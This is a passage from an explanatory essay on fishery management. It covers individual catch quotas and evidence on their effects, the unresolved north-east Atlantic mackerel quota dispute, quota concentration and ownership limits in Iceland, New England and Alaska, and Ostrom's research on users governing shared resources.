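The best evidence on safety comes from the sablefish fishery off the US West Coast, which also changed from a race to individual quotas. In *The Effect of Rights-Based Fisheries Management on Risk Taking and Fishing Safety*, Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz (2016) matched records of fishing trips there to the weather. They estimated that quotas reduced the rate of fishing on high-wind days by 79%. Most skippers stopped sailing in dangerous weather without a ban, because it no longer won them more fish.

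The 1995 quotas changed much less for the halibut stock. Managers had a total catch limit before the quotas and kept one afterward. The stock then declined from the late 1990s until about 2012, which the joint commission's scientists attribute mainly to slower-growing fish and weaker generations of young. Quotas can't prevent those changes, but they may make a lower limit easier to accept, because every owner takes the same percentage cut and doesn't have to fear that a faster neighbor will catch the difference.

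### Tests across many fisheries

One fishery can't show whether quotas work in general, and Alaska's managers were unusually capable. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, looked for an effect in catch records from 11,135 fisheries worldwide between 1950 and 2003. Of these, 121 had individual quotas or a close variant by 2003. Costello and colleagues counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10% of its highest catch up to then.

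By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed on this measure, but those with quotas had collapsed at only about half the rate of the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before quotas became common. A first regression estimated that quotas reduced the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points.

Quotas were most common in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where fisheries might have done better even without them. Costello and colleagues therefore matched fisheries with quotas to similar ones without them, by ecosystem, genus or species. The quota fisheries still had a collapse rate about 7 percentage points lower. Each further year under quotas lowered the rate by another 0.4 to 0.5 points, roughly enough to cancel the yearly rise of 0.54 points in other fisheries. In their model, 9% of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003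 if all had switched to quotas in 1970 and benefited as much.

That projection is a large extrapolation, because it applies the experience of about 1% of fisheries to the rest, including many where nobody counts the catch. Matching fisheries by species or ecosystem also doesn't account for the quality of government. A country that can run a quota system can usually pay for surveys, inspect landings and resist pressure for a higher limit, and any of these might prevent a collapse.

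Another weakness is that the study's measure of collapse is based on catch. A small catch can mean that few fish are left, but it can also mean that managers have cut the limit to let the stock recover, or that buyers have lost interest. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that a measure based on the stock would be better and that theirs may overcount collapses. They argued that this made their test conservative, and they found the same pattern at stricter thresholds of 1% to 6%.

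Every quota in the study was a share of a scientifically determined total catch, but the comparison group included fisheries with no cap as well as fisheries with one. The benefit could therefore come from the cap, from dividing it, or from both, which is the most serious problem with using the study to decide which rule works.

Michael Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) separated fleet-wide caps from individual quotas in *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?*, a comparison of 345 stocks. Fleets overexploited 9% of the stocks with individual quotas, 13% of those with only a fleet-wide cap, and 41% of those where managers limited only effort, for instance by restricting days at sea. Most of the drop in overexploitation therefore came with the cap. Individual quotas kept catches closer to the limit from year to year, but neither rule had a detectable effect on the size of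 stocks relative to their targets. A stock's region mattered more than any of the rules, which supports the suspicion that good government explains part of the earlier result.

Dividing the cap arguably still helps to protect it. A quota is worth more when the stock is healthy, so its owner has a reason to support a lower limit, whereas fishermen in a race tend to lobby for a higher one. Costello and colleagues relied on this argument. It fails for an owner who would rather catch everything now and invest the money, which can be more profitable if the fish reproduce slowly enough. They considered such cases rare, and in the example above the most profitable stock, 60,000 tonnes, is larger than the 50,000 that gives the biggest catch. But a ruthless owner with better uses for the money is the most likely exception, and only a binding total cap protects the stock from that owner.

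Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested whether quotas slow the race. They paired each of 39 US fisheries that had adopted quotas or similar shares, including Pacific halibut, Atlantic cod and Gulf of Mexico red snapper, with a similar fishery that had not. For each pair, they compared how the catch was spread over the months before and after the change. On average, quotas lengthened the season, both in a pooled model and when the separate results for the pairs were combined.

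This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because a change in fuel prices or the weather would affect both fisheries in a pair. But boats that leave a fishery when it adopts quotas may move to the neighboring fishery and speed up the race there, which would exaggerate the difference. Monthly figures also miss any change within a month, such as a season that grows from two days to three weeks, and the study left out Alaskan crab because it had no monthly data for that fishery.

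Birkenbach and colleagues also found exceptions in fisheries where boats catch several species. Some crews caught the less valuable species faster after the change, to leave more time to fish carefully for the valuable ones. A quota ends the race only for the fish it covers, and only if the regulator has the authority to give every competitor a share.

In many places no regulator does. An earlier study extrapolated the trend in collapses and projected that every fishery in the world could collapse by 2048, a forecast that other scientists disputed from the start. The FAO's 2025 review of 2,570 marine stocks classed 35.5% as overfished, meaning they were below a sustainable level. That category is broader than collapse, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

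### Mackerel, a cap nobody can divide

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic swim through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and through international waters where Russian boats catch them. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that these governments consult, advises on the total catch each year. No authority can make the governments follow this advice. Each government sets a quota for its own fleet, and many of those fleets fish under individual quotas.

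Until the mid-2000s, Iceland caught almost no mackerel. Its catch then rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025). The Faroe Islands' catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. The governments have had no agreed set of quotas since 2010, and catches have exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39%.

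| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527,000–572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | 927,000–1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 | 21% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (expected) | 31% |

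For years with a range, the last column measures from the top of the range. The total catch stayed below the sum of the declared quotas every year from 2019 to 2024. According to these records, the excess came from the governments together allowing too much, not from fleets ignoring their governments.

In 2025, ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit of 3.07 million, the lowest level that had produced good numbers of young fish in the past. It advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70% below the previous year's advice. It estimated a 50% chance that the stock would still be below that limit in 2027 even with that catch, and a 39% chance with no fishing at all.

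On December 15, 2025, the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands signed an agreement that runs through 2028. The Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks* reproduces the text, which sets a total catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71% above the advice. That figure came from another scenario in the ICES report, with a 57% chance of staying below the limit. The UK took 30.55% of the total, Norway 26.40%, the Faroe Islands 12% and Iceland 10.50%.

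These shares add up to 79.45%, or about 237,600 tonnes, so the four parties' quotas alone exceeded what the scientists advised for everyone. That left 20.55%, about 61,400 tonnes, for the EU, Greenland and Russia, but Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, more than the amount left for all three.

The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) defended the deal as a step toward one that would include all six coastal parties. By its count, the deal reduced fishing pressure by 9.23% of the total cap, on top of 10.25% from earlier deals. EU fishing companies objected that the deal rewarded overfishing and put boats that followed the scientific advice at a disadvantage, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*. Both can be right, since an agreement can reduce the combined claims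 and still give the largest shares to countries that raised their catches while there was no agreement.

The formula for n users helps explain why a partial deal is so hard to make strict. If seven equal users share the example fishery, each earns $400,000 a year. If four of them act as one restrained user, they earn $1.02 million together instead of $1.6 million, because the three outsiders fish more when the four fish less. Each outsider's income rises from $400,000 to $1.02 million. The fishery's total income rises, but the deal's members are worse off. The real parties aren't equal, and the four that made the deal avoided that loss by keeping nearly four-fifths of a high total.

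The EU's experience fits this account. Its governments first followed the scientific advice and cut their mackerel quotas by 70%. On March 30, 2026, they replaced that with a 48% cut because other countries hadn't agreed to go further, as Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026) reports. A 48% cut from the 2025 advice gives almost exactly the 299,010 tonnes that the four others had chosen. At any fixed share, following the advice would have given EU boats about 42% less quota than the smaller cut did. If that share were a fifth, they would have left about 25,000 more tonnes in the sea, where every other fleet could also have fished for them.

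The others tried a rule against Russia that didn't need its consent. North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission measures that came into force on August 28, 2026, cap Russian mackerel catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), other members may not refuel boats that carry Russian mackerel above that limit or take fish from them at sea. The rule could matter a great deal if it holds, since Russian boats have in the past taken around 90% of their mackerel in international waters. But it limits the smallest part of the excess. Even with no Russian catch, the four parties' quotas would be 36% above the advice for 2026.

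A month later, ICES advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice its advice for 2026, and estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). Ian Gatt, who chairs a group of Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, said the improvement vindicated the total the governments had chosen for 2026.

The forecasts from a year earlier don't support that. In its 2025 report, ICES expected a spawning stock in 2026 of 2.75 million tonnes if fleets followed the advice and 2.73 million if they caught 299,010 tonnes. The extra fishing would have nearly all of its effect later. The governments took a risk with a depleted stock when they set the limit. The first new estimate put the stock above both forecasts, for reasons they had neither caused nor known about.

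The advice also leaves fleets less room to fish than a doubling suggests. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut and the stock as still overfished. The advice could be both a doubling and a cut if the 11% is measured against the catch ICES expects for 2026, as ICES did with catch changes the year before. That catch would be about 397,000 tonnes, more than twice what the scientists had advised and a third more than the four governments' cap.

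## What stops the most efficient from buying up the quotas?

Individual quotas keep the owner of a fast boat from taking other owners' fish, but the owner can still buy their quotas. Economists usually count this as an advantage, because each sale moves fishing rights to someone who can use them more profitably. Whether anyone else benefits depends on where the extra profit comes from.

### Why quota moves to the lowest-cost operator

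Suppose fish sells for $5 a pound, and one crew spends $3 to catch a pound while another spends $2.50. If both discount future income at 10% a year, the right to catch one pound every year is worth $20 to the first crew and $25 to the second. Both gain if the first crew sells the right to the second at any price in between.

A low-cost crew's costs rise as it runs out of good fishing days, so it may stop buying quota before it owns all of it. It stops when an extra pound is worth no more to it than to the seller. But a company that can add boats and spread the cost of a processing plant over more fish may never reach that point. The economist Phuong Ho found that trading reduced fishermen's production costs when Norway made its quotas tradable in the 2000s.

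The buyer's bid is the same however it saves the 50 cents. The skipper may know the grounds better or have a more efficient engine. Or the owner may pay the crew less, close a plant in a village that has no other employer, or use gear that tears up the seabed. In those cases, part of the saving is a loss to someone outside the sale. One test is whether the buyer could still outbid the seller after compensating the crew, the village and anyone else who loses.

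Cod quotas for Iceland's small boats became tradable in 2001. *Redistribution in Environmental Permit Markets* (Aspelund, 2025) linked the boats' catches and quota trades to their workers' tax records. After trading began, boats that caught more fish per day of labor gained 15 percentage points of the harvest relative to their original quotas. The fleet needed about 12% less labor as a result, and the earnings gap between low- and high-income fishery workers widened by 25%.

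In Iceland, the winning boats were more productive and paid their crews better. Union agreements give crews a fixed share of the revenue, and they work as a conduct rule because they prevent owners from competing by cutting that share. They don't protect the number of jobs, and the savings came from cutting jobs. In British Columbia's halibut fishery, where many crews rent their quota, the rent often takes more than half of what the fish sells for, and boat owners commonly deduct it before calculating the crew's shares.

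### Iceland's largest companies

Iceland extended tradable quotas to all species in 1991. The ten largest companies then owned 24% of the total, measured in cod-equivalents, which weight each species by its value relative to cod. The ten largest now hold 57.7%, and the twenty largest hold 76.8%, according to *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*, a report by the Icelandic research institute Matís. The report attributes part of the increase to the price of modern vessels and processing equipment, which only larger companies can afford.

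The law limits each company to 12% of the quota in the main system and 5% in the separate system for coastal boats. On paper, no company exceeds the main limit. In January 2023, the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023) put the largest, Brim, at 11.34%. For the 2025–26 season, Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* put Brim at 9.16% and Samherji, the second largest of the 377 companies with quota, at 8.58%.

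Even if every company kept to the spirit of Iceland's 12% limit, nine could own the country's entire quota. Companies can also get around the limit without setting up shell companies, because a stake in another firm counts toward a company's limit only if it owns at least half of that firm. A company at the limit could therefore own 49% of each of two others at the limit and have a large say over 36% of the quota. Samherji, for example, has long been the largest shareholder in Síldarvinnslan, another of the biggest quota holders, with a stake below half.

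The government has tried to close this gap for about a decade. A 2020 draft bill would have given groups until the end of the 2025–26 fishing year to get below the limit, as Ramsden (2020) reported in *Icelandic groups given six years to restructure quota ownership*. In spring 2025, the fisheries ministry proposed counting companies' quotas together once one owned 20% of another. Matís reports that the draft drew heavy criticism and went no further.

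In July 2025, Iceland's parliament passed a law raising the fee that companies pay for using the resource. The fee is meant to take 33% of fishing profits, but companies sell much of their catch to their own processing plants, and the ministry concluded that those prices understated the catch's value. The law bases the calculation on auction prices for cod and haddock and on Norwegian prices for herring, blue whiting and mackerel. WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country* reports that the government expected up to 10 billion krónur a year on top of the 10.2 billion it already collected. The law passed 34 to 23 after 160 hours of debate, the longest in the parliament's history.

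The fee gives the public more of the money, but it doesn't slow concentration. If it takes a third of every owner's profit, the quota in the example above is worth $13.40 to the high-cost crew and $16.75 to the low-cost one, so the low-cost crew still outbids the other. The new formula also hasn't raised the fee steadily. In October 2026, the head of Brim said fees had fallen since the year before and that nobody dared to invest under such an unpredictable system (Gunnarsson, 2026, *Veiðigjöldin lækkað en ekki hækkað á þessu ári*).

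Before the law changed, coastal towns were already losing the kind of jobs that the industry had warned a higher fee would eliminate. The Reykjavík Grapevine's *The Layoffs In Fish Processing* (2025) describes 34 dismissals at a plant in Þorlákshöfn after a merger. It also describes 31 at a Brim subsidiary in Hafnarfjörður, which the company blamed partly on a smaller cod catch. Jonas Henningsson, who runs a boat in Þorlákshöfn with a brother, gets offers for it every day. Large companies have bought all the other boats of its kind in town, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Islandsk professor*, a news agency story from August 2026.

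In the same story, the economist Thorvaldur Gylfason calls the largest quota owners oligarchs who have taken over Icelandic politics, and says no politician dares to change the system. Later that month, Icelanders voted against reopening talks on joining the European Union, which the industry association had opposed. *Iceland's EU vote was really about fish* (Strong, 2026) attributes the result to fears of losing national control over quotas and fishing waters.

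The vote is weak evidence for Gylfason's claim, because people can want Iceland to control its fish without wanting a few companies to own the rights. The fee law is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since the owners fought that law and lost. But the government had promised that the fee would not change the quota system itself, and the bill that would have changed who can own quota stalled.

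### A limit in New England

New England's fishery managers didn't adopt a limit on how much groundfish quota (for cod, haddock, flounder and similar species) one owner could hold until 2017, seven years after most of the fleet began fishing under shares of the catch. An owner's shares may average no more than 15.5% across the stocks.

That year, a federal judge sentenced Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the region's largest fleets, to 46 months in prison. Rafael had reported roughly 780,000 pounds of fish as other species, mostly to pass off fish with scarce quotas as fish with plentiful ones. Regulators check a captain's report of the catch against the report of the dealer who buys it. Rafael owned both the boats and the dealer, so the two false reports matched.

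A 2019 settlement forced Rafael out of fishing for good. Blue Harvest, a company backed by private equity, bought many of his boats and permits and then went bankrupt in 2023. Removing one dominant owner did little to spread the quota among small owners, because the settlement didn't give them the money to outbid a large company.

### Alaska's restrictions on each quota

Since 1995, Alaska's halibut and sablefish program has relied less on holding limits than on restrictions that stay with a quota whoever buys it. Its holding limits are far stricter than Iceland's, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the halibut quota depending on the area. But Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, left them out of their analysis because of evidence that fishermen find ways around them.

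Each quota belongs to a vessel class. Halibut quota in Class D is only for boats up to 35 feet long, Class C is for boats from 35 to 60 feet, and Class B is for longer ones. Class A quota, about 3% of the total, can be used on a boat of any size, including ships that process fish at sea. The classes keep large boats from taking over the small boats' quota. In addition, no boat may land more than about 0.5% of the total halibut, which keeps at least 200 boats in the fishery, though one person can own several.

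The program also turned small initial quotas into blocks that owners must sell whole. Nobody could hold more than two blocks of halibut quota until 2007, when the limit rose to three, and anyone with more than one block may not hold unblocked quota. So a company can't assemble a large holding from hundreds of small ones, and newcomers can find quota in small amounts.

The strictest rule requires quota owners in Classes B, C and D to be individuals and to be on board when the boat fishes. This keeps out distant investors and limits how much one person can use, since nobody can be on two boats at once. Leasing is also forbidden in these classes except in emergencies, such as a death or military deployment.

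The owner-on-board rule has had large exceptions. Companies that received quota at the start are exempt, and individuals who received it then may hire a skipper. Some of these initial recipients bought more quota and hired skippers to fish it, until regulators barred the practice in 2014 for most quota bought after early 2010. Owners without a boat can also ride along on someone else's and split the proceeds, which is effectively leasing.

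Even so, ownership remains far more dispersed than in Iceland. The 1995 survey described earlier implies about 5,300 holders of halibut quota. By 2011, over 2,600 still received an annual allowance, according to Kroetz and colleagues. The number of holders fell by roughly half, but the restrictions kept consolidation from going nearly as far as it did in Iceland.

### Keeping processors out, and reserving quota for towns

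Atlantic Canada bars processing companies from acquiring licenses for its inshore fleet of boats under 65 feet and requires license holders to do the fishing themselves. This separation protects fishermen's bargaining power, because a plant that owns no quota has to buy its fish from someone else. As the Rafael case shows, it also gives regulators two independent records of each catch.

Processors got around the ban with contracts. A company would lend a fisherman the money for a license, and in return the fisherman agreed to sell the company the catch and transfer the license to whomever it chose. In 2007, the federal government gave license holders seven years to end such agreements. Kirby Elson, a Labrador fisherman, refused to end his and went to court, but lost on appeal in 2019. The ban became a binding regulation in 2021. The government could learn very little from the owner's name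 on a license, so the new rules cover who controls the license's use.

Iceland gives boats and their crews' work some protection by requiring owners to catch at least half of each year's allocation instead of renting it all out. Aspelund found that in 16% of cases, firms caught just over the required half, a sign that many would have rented out more if they could. Companies with several boats can get around the rule by moving quota within their own fleets.

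Iceland also reserves 10% to 15% of the catch for a separate market where small boats trade quota and large boats can't buy it. Quota there has sold for about 30% less than in the main market. Unusually many boats fall just under the size limit, which suggests that owners build or choose boats to qualify.

Other reserves go to places instead of boats. Before Iceland divides the catch among quota holders, it sets some aside for fishing towns, boats that fish with baited lines, recreational fishing and a few other uses. The amount set aside fell by 1,210 tonnes, or 5.8%, for 2026–27 because catch limits for the main species fell. The minister in charge has announced a full review of the towns' quota, according to Skessuhorn's *Ráðherra boðar heildar endurskoðun byggðakvótans* (2026).

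Alaska's Community Development Quotas give roughly a tenth of the Bering Sea catch of most major species to six nonprofit groups that represent 65 coastal villages. The groups can't sell these rights permanently, so no company can buy the villages out. But they can lease out each year's catch, and have leased much of it to companies that run factory ships from Seattle. Several groups have also bought stakes in such companies. The villages get income, which was the main purpose, but the quotas don't ensure that local people do the fishing or that the ships fish with more restraint.

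### What the Alaskan restrictions cost

Alaska issued some quota with few restrictions and most with many, so Kroetz and colleagues could compare the prices of the two kinds. A restriction that makes fishing more expensive should lower a quota's price, because the price reflects the profit buyers expect from the quota in all future years. The researchers analyzed 3,138 halibut sales and 1,263 sablefish sales from 2000 to 2011, excluding gifts and sales within families, and adjusted for season, area and year.

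| Restriction | Halibut, price per pound | Sablefish, price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Class B instead of A, unblocked | −$2.63 | −$1.39 |
| Class C instead of A, unblocked | −$3.04 | −$1.61 |
| Class D instead of A, unblocked | −$5.24 | No Class D |
| Blocked instead of unblocked, Class B | −$1.55 | −$1.90 |
| Blocked instead of unblocked, Class C | −$2.19 | −$2.23 |
| Blocked instead of unblocked, Class D | −$2.54 | No Class D |

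In those years, boats of the same size and type landed Class A and Class B halibut, so the $2.63 difference is the price of freedoms other than boat size, such as leasing, company ownership and sending the boat out without the owner.

Kroetz and colleagues multiplied these differences by the amount of restricted quota and estimated that the restrictions had reduced the total value of halibut quota by $117 million, or 25%, and sablefish quota by $39 million, or 9%. The statistical margins run from $95 million to $140 million for halibut and from $16 million to $63 million for sablefish. These are one-time losses in asset value, not yearly losses. For comparison, the halibut catch sold for $205 million in 2011.

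The calculation assumes that without the restrictions, all halibut quota would be worth as much as Class A is now. But Class A accounted for only 1% of the halibut sales with a recorded price. Part of its premium may also come from scarcity, because companies that want halibut quota can buy little else, and that part would vanish if regulators lifted the restrictions.

A price gap can greatly overstate the loss from keeping quota markets separate. Despite the 30% gap in Iceland, Aspelund estimated that keeping the small-boat market separate lost only about 5% of the gains from trading. If the markets merged, the gap would close after a modest amount of quota had moved, so most of the quota would never earn the higher profit. Price gaps probably overstate the loss from Alaska's vessel classes too. The overstatement is smaller for the owner-on-board rule, which can add to the cost of every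 pound of fish.

Even a perfect estimate of the lost quota value would not equal the cost to society. Suppose a restriction leads a boat to hire one more deckhand for $50,000 a year. The owner's profit falls by $50,000, and the quota's price falls with it. But if the deckhand would otherwise have earned $40,000 elsewhere, society loses only $10,000 worth of work. The quota's price also leaves out whatever a town gains from keeping its fleet, and any damage that a more profitable boat would have done to the seabed. In a report on a proposed program for trawlers, Kroetz and Sanchirico write that judging such rules requires a value for their social benefits, which they did not estimate.

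The loss also falls mostly on people who received their quota free, while newcomers pay less. Blocked Class D halibut quota sells for about $7.80 a pound less than unblocked Class A. On a typical purchase of 5,000 pounds, that saves a buyer with a small boat about $39,000.

### Limits on radio spectrum

Mobile phone companies compete for radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry calls and data. Two networks that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so governments license the frequencies, and many limit how much spectrum one operator may hold. These limits are easier to enforce than fishing limits because there are few operators, their masts are visible, and operators need permission to transfer a license.

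In 1994, the United States limited each mobile operator to 45 megahertz of spectrum in any one area, shortly before it auctioned licenses that would bring in new competitors. Regulators raised the limit in 2001 and abolished it in 2003. Mergers reduced the number of national operators from six to four by the end of 2005, but the average price per minute of a call kept falling. This is some evidence that the limit was no longer needed to hold prices down, though technology was improving so quickly that prices might have fallen even faster with six operators.

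In a 2008 auction, Canada reserved part of the spectrum for new entrants and barred them from selling it to the large operators for five years. Several companies entered, but by 2015 the three national operators had bought two of them, including one whose reserved spectrum they could buy once the restriction expired. Others survived, and in 2019 Canada's Competition Bureau reported that the national operators charged 35% to 40% less where a smaller rival had more than 5.5% of the market. Entrants may have chosen the most promising cities, which could explain part of this difference, but its size suggests that reserving spectrum helped customers where the entrants lasted.

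Keeping prices down can't justify limiting how much fishing quota one company holds. Iceland exports nearly all of its fish to markets where many countries compete, so a dominant Icelandic company can't do much to raise the price of cod. It can still have power over crews and towns with few other employers, and over the government that sets its quota.

### Efficiency against dispersed ownership

Economists object that trading restrictions are an expensive way to help people. Aspelund estimated that Iceland's use requirement sacrifices $6.19 in profit for each dollar it moves from the upper half of fishery workers to the lower half, several times the cost of moving that dollar through the US tax system. If low incomes are the problem, a government could let the most efficient companies fish and tax them.

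The objection is weaker when the aim is to preserve work. Aspelund put the cost of Iceland's separate small-boat market at about $76,000 a year for each job it created, which is within the range for government job programs in rich countries. The estimate covers 1999 to 2003 and treats the fleet as unchanging, so it leaves out any savings from companies replacing small boats with larger ones. A tax helps displaced crews only if the money reaches them, and Iceland's ministers promised to spend the new fee revenue on projects such as roads.

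Restrictions on trade are also a poorly targeted defense against ruthlessness, because they stop skilled skippers from expanding as well as those who cut corners. Conduct rules deal more directly with low pay or damage to the seabed, and they let skilled skippers expand. They are less effective against concentrated power, because a company can treat its crews well and still own enough of the fishery to influence the rules. Only a limit on ownership addresses that, and it has to count everything a company influences, as Iceland's 20% proposal would have done.

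Such a limit is easier to pass before companies have bought quotas. Alaska attached its restrictions before it handed out the quotas, so no buyer lost an unrestricted right it had paid for. Icelandic companies have been buying quota since 1991, and a limit that counted partial ownership could force some of them to sell. The 2020 draft would have given them six years to do so. Six years have now passed, and the limit still doesn't count stakes below half.

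## When can users restrain one another without an outside authority?

Iceland's parliament could limit what the largest quota owners control, but so far it hasn't. Users who can restrain one another don't have to wait for a government to act. Many economists and officials have doubted that users can do this, partly because of a famous essay.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. The herdsmen therefore keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin proposed either dividing the pasture into private property or keeping it public and restricting who may use it.

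Hardin thought appeals to conscience would make matters worse. His main subject was population growth, and he argued that if a society merely asks people to have fewer children, those who ignore the request will leave more descendants. If children take after their parents, conscience gradually dies out, much as Bostrom's eudaemonic agents do. Hardin pointed out that nobody relies on such appeals to stop bank robbers. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" instead.

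That phrase leaves open who does the coercing, and Hardin later said he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. Users could coerce one another, but they would face a second dilemma. Writing rules and punishing cheats takes effort, and even those who don't help benefit, so a purely selfish user would leave the work to others. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had done this work anyway.

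### Taking turns in Alanya, guarding territory in Maine

About 100 fishermen worked from small boats off Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast. By the early 1970s, they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative spent about ten years trying out rules before they settled on a rotation.

Each September, the fishermen list everyone eligible to fish and every usable site, spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from the next. They draw lots for starting sites. Each boat moves one site east every day from September to January, then one site west every day from January to May. Because the fish migrate along the coast, this gives every boat a similar chance at them.

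The rotation takes almost no effort to enforce. A cheat would want one of the best sites, and the fisherman whose turn it is will be there at dawn to object. The others support him because they want to keep their own turns. Like an individual quota, the rotation removes the reward for getting to the fish first, but nobody has to weigh a catch. However, it doesn't limit the total catch or clearly limit how many people may join. Ostrom classed Alanya's system as fragile for reasons like these.

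Maine's lobster fishermen control who fishes near their harbors. A state license makes it legal to set traps, but the anthropologist James Acheson found in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988) that newcomers also needed to be accepted by a harbor's fishermen, who treated the nearby waters as theirs. The fishermen might first warn an intruder by tying a knot around a buoy. If the traps stayed, someone would cut them loose. This was illegal, but the victims rarely went to the police.

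Acheson found that lobster fishermen earned more in the territories that their owners defended most strictly, where fewer boats worked. Some of these territories lay around islands and may have had better fishing to begin with. State laws also restrain fishermen by protecting egg-bearing females and lobsters that are too small or too large.

### What lasting arrangements have in common

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find which rules worked. They recorded 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about how much users may take, when or where. No particular rule was associated with success everywhere. In her Nobel Prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes giving up that search and looking for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, which she called design principles. The right-hand column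 below gives a reason each might matter against a ruthless user.

| Design principle | Possible effect on a ruthless user |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Outsiders can't take what members leave |
| Rules suit local conditions, and users' costs match their benefits | Fewer users gain by breaking the rules |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | Users can close loopholes as they find them |
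| Monitors are users or answer to users | The people whom cheating hurts do the checking |
| Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders | Cheating stops paying, but one mistake doesn't start a feud |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A rich user can't win by dragging out a case |
| The government accepts the users' right to make rules | A cheat can't get officials to overrule them |
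| Large systems have several layers of organization | One local group can't pass its damage on to the next |

None of the groups punished a violation by having everyone overuse the resource from then on, as many theorists had assumed they would. That punishment would hurt the restrained users as much as the cheat.

Bodrum, also in Turkey, had few of these features. With government encouragement, some owners bought trawlers in the 1970s. The early trawlers made good money, which attracted more, and trawlers entered coastal waters legally reserved for small boats. The small-boat fishermen formed a cooperative, but it couldn't control the trawlers and later disbanded.

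In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, owners of large beach nets took turns, as in Alanya. Taking turns kept them from racing one another but did not stop them from investing in too many nets. Each new net lengthened everyone else's wait, and villagers with political connections kept officials from enforcing a limit on new nets. The number grew far beyond what the fish could support.

In the earlier fishery model, free entry eliminates the $6.4 million a year that a fleet of the most profitable size would earn, and outsiders with cheaper boats push the original crews into a loss. Local owners therefore gain nothing from restraint unless they can close the fishery to outsiders.

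### How good is the field evidence?

Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed, 18 (72%) performed well. Ostrom puts the figure for 12 government-managed systems at 40% but also counts seven successes among them, which would be 58%, so the gap may be modest. A study of over 100 systems in Nepal found better harvests where farmers ran crude canals of mud, rock and sticks than where national agencies ran modern concrete ones.

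Governments have also destroyed working arrangements. Many developing countries nationalized forests and water in the 1950s and 1960s, and the limits users had set themselves lost their legal standing. According to Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), the governments couldn't afford guards, so resources once governed by local rules became open to anyone in practice.

Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed over 100 studies that tested the design principles, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them. Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that clear limits on membership mattered more where the resource moves, as fish do, while monitoring mattered more where it stays put. Rules that suited local conditions and shared costs fairly mattered everywhere.

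These reviews show that the principles and success tend to occur together, not that one causes the other. People who already trust each other may find it easier both to write rules and to limit their catch. Researchers also tend to study groups that have lasted long enough to attract their interest. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher decides who gets which rule.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

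Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether strangers could manage a common pool by talking, fining each other, or both. Eight players received tokens each round and divided them between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other was the common pool, whose total return rose and then fell as the group invested more. Players shared that return in proportion to their investments.

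With X tokens in the pool, the group earned 18X − X²/4 cents more than in the safe market. This extra income is the rent from the fishery model, with tokens instead of boats. It peaks at $3.24, when the pool holds 36 tokens. Eight players who each consider only their own earnings put in eight tokens apiece, 64 in all, and gain $1.28 as a group, or about 40% of the maximum.

The researchers gave players either 10 or 25 tokens. With 25, a few players could do much more damage. Ostrom summarized the results below, which include a later series in which players could adopt their own system of fines.

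| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of maximum gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 10 | 37% | None possible |
| Invest only | 25 | −3% | None possible |
| Talk before each round | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other without talking | 25 | 39%, before the cost of fines | None possible |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | Not given |
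| Choose their own fines (4 groups) | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Decline to adopt fines (2 groups) | 25 | 56% | 42% |

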